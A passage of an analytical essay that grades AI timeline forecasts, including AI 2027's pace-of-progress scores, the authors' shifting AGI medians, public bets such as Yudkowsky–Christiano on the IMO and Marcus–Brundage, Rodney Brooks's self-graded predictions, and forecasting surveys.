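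This is a large revision, but it doesn't bring him close to Anthropic's forecast. His median was still early 2031 for a weaker milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would lose less by firing everyone who works on AI R&D than by going back to the AI of 2020. He is cautious mainly because AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. In November he had also said that if June 2026 matched the fast timeline, with engineers three times as fast and AI usually completing multi-week tasks, he would still give only a 15% chance to powerful AI by early 2027.

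Anthropic's June essay also fits poorly with its 2025 forecast. In Greenblatt's timeline, powerful AI comes nine months after AI can usually do two-week tasks. Under Anthropic's new projection, AI could first do tasks of that length in January 2027 at the earliest. With the same nine-month gap, powerful AI would arrive in October 2027, three months after Greenblatt's cut-off.

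## Grading AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* came with its own dated predictions, whereas Greenblatt had to write Anthropic's milestones himself. The scenario's authors use these predictions both to check it and to revise their forecasts. Under the method, as the AI Futures Project describes it, a forecaster writes down a detailed path, waits, measures how fast the world is moving along it, and adjusts the remaining dates to match that pace.

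### From a late valuation to a later forecast

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) contains the authors' first grades. It gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as the scenario.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, rose from $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 to $500 billion six months later, in October. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, after roughly two and a half months. Dividing the scenario's time by the real time gives 2.5/6, or about 42%. The authors' own figure was 44%, as Lifland later mentioned in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

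They then apply the average pace to the dates that are still to come:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

In AI 2027, AI takes over all coding at about the start of 2027, 1.75 years after the start of April 2025 (2025.25). At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 2.69 years and happen in December 2027. Superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029.

The formula assumes that the world will keep moving at the same fraction of the scenario's speed, even through 2027, when the fictional AI systems greatly speed up their own development. The authors also expected growth in computing and research staff to slow. When they allowed for this with their newer model, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

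### The February grades

The overall pace of 65% averages very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug fixes, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a forecasting survey were also too optimistic about this benchmark. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing was mostly on schedule, except that the authors doubted whether any company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.

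The worst score was 17%, for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up research on AI software. Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast, since the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score is low mainly because they started from the wrong level, and that they now think uplift in April 2025 was lower than they had assumed. Suppose the scenario has AI speeding up research by 10% at first and by 20% a year later, while the true figures are 5% and 10%. The speed-up has doubled on schedule, but it has only reached the scenario's starting level, so its measured pace is zero. The lower starting level explains the low score, but it also means AI has further to go to reach the uplift the scenario predicts.

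Time horizons got two scores because the growth of METR's 80% horizon was compared with two predictions. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the authors had publicised, which contained a coding error. Taken alone, the first score would put full coding automation in December 2026, and the second would put it in November 2027.

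### Choosing an average

The authors graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The authors sensibly preferred the lower, category-based figures because they are fairly sure how much computing there will be and much less sure what AI will be able to do with it.

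The choice still matters a good deal for the dates. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the post giving a preliminary pace of about 75%, and in August the group put it at 70–90%. Applying the simple formula to these figures gives:

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest category average | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
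| 65% | February, headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | July note, and February mean of individual items | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | February, median of individual items | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | August, top of the range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Faster progress explains only part of the rise since February. For the August grades, the AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also graded uplift inside AI companies separately from uplift for the public. There is a case for leaving expired predictions out of a speed estimate, since they may be a poor guide to how fast AI is moving now, but any measure of AI 2027's accuracy needs to include them.

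The largest error in August concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the authors were using. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author wondered whether they should have left this category out, since the pace of AI progress doesn't depend on whether the public notices. That is a good argument, and accepting it would have made the forecast date earlier, but they thought of it after seeing the score. If forecasters choose which categories to count after seeing the results, the measured pace can change without any change in AI.

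### Grading words instead of numbers

The authors judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. For example, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, and the agents struggled to find many users. The scenario also described AI models trained to follow a written specification, but the authors admit that this was already true when they wrote it. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most.

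Some predictions are too vague to grade. AI 2027 predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and its authors counted this as correct. A reader who had imagined daily or weekly retraining gave it a B or B-minus. AI 2027 also predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction covered only behaviour that users had not encouraged. Users had partly prompted Grok, so the authors could not say whether the incident counted.

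The scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", did worse. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a priority. The authors think they would have heard if this had happened. They also conclude that the leading companies have not reached the level of security the scenario described. But the scenario put China's best models about six months behind, and one analysis the authors cite puts the gap at about seven.

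### Gradings by other people

Self-grading is a weakness, although the authors publish a spreadsheet of their estimates, so readers can redo the calculations. Several other people have also graded the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and judged events to be about one month behind the scenario. A one-month delay over the six months since publication is a pace of about 83%.

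*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) is a larger project that follows 53 predictions. A consultant in Hamburg with no connection to AI 2027's authors presented it on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. AI agents gather the evidence, and the consultant approves every change to a prediction's status.

| Status in April 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
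| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27, or 51% of all the predictions. Leaving out the ones nobody can test yet raises the share to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87%. The tracker's author considers 51% broadly in line with the official pace of 65%, but the first number is a share of predictions and the second is a speed. Every prediction in a scenario could come true at half speed, or half of them could come true on time and the rest never. The tracker also uses the official grades as a reference point where it can, so it is not a fully independent check.

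It finds that risks seem to be arriving before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. Most of the predicted capabilities were late, according to its author, but Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities on its own. In the scenario, a fictional model called Agent-2 can do this in early 2027. If the pattern holds, using one multiplier for the pace of the whole scenario could mislead people who are preparing for a particular danger.

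People have also graded "Situational Awareness", a June 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do* (2026) named revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure in March was $60 billion. A reader objected that this was within a factor of two with three months to go, and Harris softened the wording. If revenue were growing tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had been, it would rise from $60 billion to $100 billion in under three months. The prediction's timing was nearly right despite the large gap in dollars, which is a good reason to express errors as delays when a quantity grows this fast.

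Another grader, commenting on Harris's post, rated three of Aschenbrenner's predictions as on track: those about AI capabilities, growth in computation and algorithms, and investment. Two were still open, including AGI by 2027. The grader rejected the prediction that freely downloadable models would fade, since the best of them were only about three to six months behind. *AI 2027*, by contrast, gets credit for predicting a similar gap, about half a year, between Chinese and American models.

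### The markers for the end of 2026

In February the authors listed what the scenario implies for the end of 2026: a leading company with $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, research uplift of 1.9 times, and an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks.

Revenue seems to have reached the scenario's marker early. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Valuations are behind the scenario. In September Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Lifland has noted that the scenario seems to show $3 trillion by December, a target even further away than the February list suggests.

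Evidence on uplift changed sharply during the year. In February, the available evidence included a METR trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down and an Anthropic staff survey reporting a median twofold coding speed-up, which implies a much smaller speed-up for research as a whole. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they say is five months ahead of the scenario.

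METR's 1.7 can be ahead of the scenario's 1.9 because the scenario's figure applies only to research on algorithms, while METR's covers overall progress. For overall progress, the original timelines model would give only 1.45 (the average of 1.9 and 1). But METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, as the figure of 1.7 suggests (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times, and the lower end of that range is behind the scenario.

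The horizon marker is the hardest to check because three working weeks, or 120 hours, is far beyond what METR can measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February, so reaching 120 hours by December would take nearly seven doublings, or one about every six weeks. The February score of 1.04 is therefore weak evidence about whether horizons will stay on the predicted path, because most of the predicted rise was still to come. The path also depends on the forecasting model used. A run of the authors' newer model, adjusted to match the scenario's speed, gives a horizon of about a year by the same date.

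Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such horizons measure performance on benchmarks rather than on real work. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts. His main evidence comes from OpenAI, while METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, which Naam says has not released comparable data. Both findings could be right if the companies differ, or if AI can greatly speed up research while still needing people to guide it through messy work.

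### How the authors' own dates moved

The authors' forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that matches top human experts. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
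|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April shift came partly from METR's revised measurements and results for new models, which led both men to assume faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought necessary for automating a company's coding from three years to one. This was largely a judgement, made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

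The dates barely changed in August, and the group felt more confident because three ways of estimating when coding would be automated gave similar answers. Kokotajlo called the answers independent and noted that the 75% pace pointed to a similar date. Three months later, METR reported a result that even his version of the model had given less than a 4% chance. The agreement was weaker evidence than it had seemed, because all three methods fed into the same model and the same people had supplied the estimates.

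By 10 November the whole group thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts aren't strictly comparable with the older ones, because since August the group has assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible.

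The reversal followed a year of headlines about forecasts moving later. In November 2025, Marcus took Kokotajlo's later date as confirmation that AGI was not coming during Trump's second term, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. But Kokotajlo had written "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which leaves a sizeable chance of an earlier date. That month, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been only their most likely year.

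Despite the note, the newspapers made mistaken comparisons in January 2026. Some also presented the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's estimates. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed the Guardian's report and mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that others on the team expected later dates, but its headline, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (the end is coming later), presented the change as a postponement of the end. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they overstated how far.

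### Late or wrong?

The authors treat progress slower than the scenario as a delay, though some of them expected it. One wrote in a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the scenario had been roughly his "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction", meaning that he gave progress about an 80% chance of being slower. A pace of 65% or 75% of the scenario's is consistent with that view.

But the rescaling formula cannot show that the scenario is wrong, since any pace above zero produces a new date. At a pace of 20%, full coding automation would move to the start of 2034. The method includes a check on whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but has no stated criterion for deciding this. The check would be much stronger with a rule fixed in advance, for instance that the scenario fails if uplift stays below a certain level while revenue and computing keep to schedule.

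One reader of Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one in which AI improves fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which it then suddenly takes over most white-collar work. Accurate predictions in the first story are weak evidence for the second, because many people who doubt the second also expected better benchmarks and higher revenue. Second Thoughts originally wrote that the two camps' predictions do not diverge until AI is far more capable, but changed this to "do not diverge much" after Lifland objected that there would be plenty of evidence before then.

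Lifland and Kokotajlo still do not know how to use such evidence to resolve their disagreement. In August a reader pointed out that their medians had not moved closer together and asked which milestones would settle the difference. Lifland replied with a discussion of how to measure the gap but named no milestone, and another reply from the group said the disagreement was "increasingly causing me angst".

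METR's estimate is the kind of evidence Lifland had in mind, since it bears on whether AI is already accelerating its own development. It persuaded Zvi Mowshowitz less than it did some others. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people were only catching up with what the companies had been reporting for months, and that some had now gone too far. Unless someone slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system exists by the end of 2028.

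## Bets and public scorecards between people who disagree

Lifland and Kokotajlo work together but can't say which milestone would settle their disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, had the same problem in 2021, although their views were much further apart. Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, with years of unusually fast economic growth, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump with little warning.

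### Looking for something to bet on

A transcript of discussions between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky records part of the search for a bet. Yudkowsky named three events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and he didn't expect the $10 trillion model until after the most dangerous period had passed. He was willing to bet on growth, and gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky expected AI to end the world before any such boom, so he could hardly win before 2045 unless it was already clear that the world was about to end.

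Yudkowsky also made few confident predictions about the near future. He thought it would be very hard to find any event in the next five years that he considered 75% likely and Christiano considered 25% likely.

They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students, and Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, each worth up to seven points. According to *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, 72 of the 630 contestants won gold in 2025.

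| At the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built beforehand can win gold within the time limits | 8% | at least 16% |
| An AI built beforehand can solve the hardest problem | 4% | no figure |

"Hardest" meant the sixth problem, or the third if the sixth was of a type that is easier for machines.

These were rough numbers. Christiano first gave 4% for a gold medal, then looked through ten past contests and found that four correct answers had often been enough. Yudkowsky had seen a public forecast of about 8% and doubled it. Because he said "at least" 16%, he could claim extra credit for a success without losing any more for a failure. Christiano asked him to name a higher figure if he wanted more credit, and then treated the prediction as exactly 16%.

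### One bit of evidence

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved the first five problems. Both models scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, and neither solved the sixth. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI had not officially entered. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company. Christiano confirmed that the gold-medal prediction had come true, according to a commenter under his post. He had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did.

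Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so the win was one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. An observer who began with equal confidence in both men would now be 67% confident in Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the same observer would have been only 52% confident in Christiano, because both men expected that outcome.

Another commenter thought that even one bit was far too much and suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05, which takes the observer from 50% to 51%. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had thought much about the Olympiad, so the bet mostly compared a few hours of guessing by each. Christiano largely agreed. He had suggested giving Yudkowsky twice as much weight as himself, but he moved that suggestion to a footnote and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

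Suppose, however, that each number did represent the forecaster's whole view of AI, and that one of the two views is correct. An observer would then need roughly 85 to 105 independent bets at 8% against 16% to become 95% confident in the correct view. Five or six bets would be enough if the forecasters gave 75% and 25%, a disagreement Yudkowsky thought they would never find.

Christiano had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", in which AI advances very abruptly, from 30% to 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and by about 2.3. Yet he warned that the result would provide little evidence on several questions behind the debate, such as whether progress is smooth in fields that attract heavy investment. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and there was hardly any trend to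 extrapolate. Although the bet was a fair test of an intuition about mathematics contests, it only weakly tested the theories that had led the two men to disagree.

Luck with the problems weakened it further. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were all rated 25 or lower, and only one earlier IMO since 2000 had five or more problems rated that low. The unsolved problem was rated 50. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40, though with far more time than contestants get. Epoch AI considers the models' reliability the real achievement, since they produced five complete proofs with one submission each. Christiano had anticipated some of this in 2021, when he raised his figure partly because a gold medal depends so much on which problems come up.

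### Brooks grades himself

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a scorecard without an opponent. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050.

A few months earlier he had written an essay on seven common errors in predicting AI:

- overestimating a technology's effects in the short run and underestimating them in the long run;
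- treating future technology as magic, with no limits that anyone can argue about;
- seeing a machine do one task well and assuming it has the wider competence a person would have;
- using words such as "learn" as if they meant the same thing for machines and people;
- assuming that exponential growth will continue;
- imagining one powerful invention arriving in a world that has otherwise stayed the same;
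- underestimating how long it takes to put a technology into use.

Critics of METR's time horizons make two of these complaints, about exponentials and about competence.

Brooks gives most events a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date, or both. He labels a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. When a date arrives, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him or tell how confident he was.

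In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though they were slightly too optimistic overall. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the long tables and graded seven more predictions before their dates. Six were "no earlier than" predictions that he is sure will hold. For example, he had said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and that robots would not give elderly people physical help with several daily tasks before then. In the seventh, a miss, he had expected space tourists to be making short suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies in that business is building new vehicles and the other has paused its flights. Nineteen predictions are still open.

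The scoring rule favours a sceptic because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens too soon. Only one of Brooks's 18 predictions about cars also has a latest date. He now thinks the robot for elderly people is "much, much further away" than 2028, but still counts the prediction as accurate. His predictions are a useful test of whether he underestimates technology, as people with short timelines accuse sceptics of doing, but they can't show whether he knows when anything will happen.

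One of Brooks's predictions is hard to grade. In 2018 he said that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already written the key paper. He counts this as correct because large language models became the accepted big thing in 2023 and the paper that introduced their basic design came out in June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. But he had predicted something "beyond deep learning", and in the post where he grades the prediction, he describes language models as built on deep learning networks. A strict grader could therefore say that the predicted event has not happened yet.

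Brooks also predicted that, before 2023, researchers would not demonstrate a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious repetition. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Whether Brooks was right or a few weeks too pessimistic depends on how much context and variety a grader requires.

Seven years into the project, Brooks also began what he calls "hemming and hawing", which means claiming accuracy when something appears to have arrived early but isn't what its promoters promised. Waymo's taxis, for instance, have no driver on board, but remote staff advise them when they get stuck. Brooks had said that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. If remote help is allowed, Waymo seems to have beaten that date by years. His case is reasonable, because he made the prediction when companies were promising cars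 that needed no such help. He was also willing to count assisted taxis towards the 50 cities, which made that prediction easier to disprove. But he chose the exception after seeing what Waymo had built, and he alone judges his predictions.

In 2025 he added five predictions for the decade to 2036, which are vaguer than his old ones. He predicted that language models able to explain which data led to their outputs will be key to deployments that aren't annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also predicted that the dexterity of deployed humanoid robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", though he allowed that it may improve markedly. He gave no measurement that would show either prediction to be wrong.

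### Marcus and Brundage: eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus agreed a bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The tasks, shortened from Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, are:

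1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives without making anything up.
2. Answer similar questions about new novels reliably, including questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times length and quality, without obvious invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
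5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, without just joining existing libraries together.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
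10. Translate arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

They say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, that two require an expert, and that four would test the limits of the most proficient people. An AI that did everything else on the list, including the proofs, would still have to produce Pulitzer-level or Oscar-level writing or make a Nobel-level discovery. One reader thought those three tasks went beyond AGI and told Marcus, "You probably got a good deal there".

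At these stakes, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he gives AI at least a 91% chance of success. The incentive is weaker than the stakes suggest, because both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the outcome affects only the choice of charity. Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

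In an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 users of the forecasting site gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Suppose that is the sceptical view, and Brundage's view is that he has a 91% chance of winning. An observer who starts with 50% confidence in each view would end up with about 10% confidence in Brundage's if AI fails, and 84% if it succeeds. This bet can provide far more evidence than the Olympiad bet did because the two sides are so far apart.

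As of October 2026, the deadline is nearly fifteen months away. The large programming projects that Greenblatt described in the spring were probably far longer than 10,000 lines, but they had bugs, and the bet requires bug-free code. Brooks wrote in January that lawyers and judges had submitted work containing precedents that language models had made up. Those cases involved careless use of ordinary tools, so they don't show what the best system could do in a supervised test. The outcome may well depend on how the bet's judges interpret "Pulitzer-calibre".

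### When the wording decides

The Olympiad bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano initially required developers to release the AI openly before the first day of the Olympiad, a condition borrowed from the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest. Yudkowsky objected that this could make a prediction false even if the technical ability existed, and Christiano didn't mind dropping it.

A dispute over dates lasted longer. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while the final terms required an AI built before the contest. Traders on the play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems later. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. According to another copy of the market, he also said that a long delay before an announcement would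 make him more doubtful, since a company could adjust its system after seeing the problems. He stated these rules before the results, which prevented a worse argument afterwards.

Small differences in wording can reverse a result. The market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) covered the same contest but required a model that some people outside the company could already use. It resolved to "no" on 29 July, just after two companies announced gold medals. Someone quoting only this market could have presented the summer of 2025 as a win for the sceptics.

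*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet made in 2023. As precautions, the bettors dropped the open-release condition and named Zvi Mowshowitz as arbiter in case they disagreed.

Marcus and Brundage rely on a panel that both must accept. The judges have broad discretion and can take months to decide. A task can count even if no company has tried it, as long as AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This prevents a lack of commercial interest from counting against AI, but the judges may have to rule on something nobody has demonstrated. The two men have already amended the mathematics task, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. They limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics and required the AI to translate all 20 papers in a test set. They left one number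 in the new rule to be announced. Judges can settle an ambiguous result, but observers then have to trust their judgement as well as the evidence.

### Who picks the questions

Two people must agree on a question before they can bet on it, so each can refuse questions they expect to lose. Christiano and Yudkowsky rejected most of the questions they considered and ended with an event that both thought unlikely. Christiano wished that his own probability had been closer to 50% and that Yudkowsky had held the more unusual view. A commenter believed that most deep learning researchers would have given a probability above 16%. If so, Yudkowsky earned his bit for an opinion shared by many people who disagreed with his wider theory.

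People who grade their own predictions have even more freedom. Brooks recalls that he almost predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the market. That was wise, but it also kept a probable miss off his scorecard. The growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is missing too, because he made no prediction about it. The rocket had flown 46 times when he wrote his list and 582 times by January 2026, a rise he says he did not foresee. A reader who looks only at the graded predictions will think he was surprised less often than he was.

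The formats also favor one side. Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten difficult tasks. If it does seven, Marcus wins just as he would if it did none, although seven would be a much better result for Brundage's general view. Similarly, Brooks is correct whenever nothing happens, and no optimist has offered competing dates. In the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky, the more alarmed party, had the easier position because he could expect to lose and still come out nearly even.

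Marcus and Brundage could make their bet fairer by each writing down a probability for every task. Marcus would then have to say how far he expects AI to get, and Brundage would get some credit even if he narrowly lost the bet. Each man would have ten scores instead of one win or loss, though the scores would be related because a single strong model might do several of the tasks. Christiano wanted something similar, "a bigger portfolio of bets", but he and Yudkowsky had managed to agree on only one.

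## Forecasting tournaments: does near-term accuracy tell forecasters apart?

Organisers of forecasting surveys and tournaments write their own questions and put them to hundreds of people, so they don't have to wait for opponents to agree on a bet. If people with short timelines forecast the next year or two better than people with long ones, that would be some reason to trust their long-run forecasts too. Two large exercises have looked for a link between near-term accuracy and long-run views, and neither found one.

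### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited 421 participants, mainly through its monthly AI newsletter and X. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
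|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
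| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, partly by luck. The RE-Bench result comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. People who answered before that had a median forecast about 30% below the final result, and those who answered afterwards had one about 10% above it, so the overall median fell between the two.

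Many people underestimated Cybench scores because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. They overestimated SWE-bench scores, partly because they knew how hard companies were working to improve them.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. Its starting figure was out of date, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. The respondents had unusually high expectations of AI, yet they expected roughly half the revenue that the companies achieved.

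They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much.

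Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of ranges that contained it was 87% for SWE-bench, only 58% for revenue, and 77% on average across the seven questions. That average is close to 80%, but it is much weaker evidence of good calibration than hundreds of independent ranges would provide, because all the ranges were scored against the same seven outcomes.

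Epoch AI then compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the AI research benchmarks, the first group scored −0.014 on average and the second +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

Forecasters with short timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those with longer timelines. Higher forecasts would have been more accurate on Cybench and less accurate on SWE-bench, and the results for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were close to the overall median forecast, so neither group had a consistent advantage.

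The comparison also leaves out most of the disagreement about timelines. About four-fifths of the group with later dates still expected HLMI by 2040, which is earlier than the median forecast in any of the AI Impacts surveys. The survey mostly compared people who expected HLMI within five years with people who expected it within fifteen, so it provides very little evidence about those who think it is many decades away.

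### A tournament with 172 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had already run a broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. The superforecasters' views on Cotra's inputs came from this tournament. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion among 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The organisers designed the incentives to encourage both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

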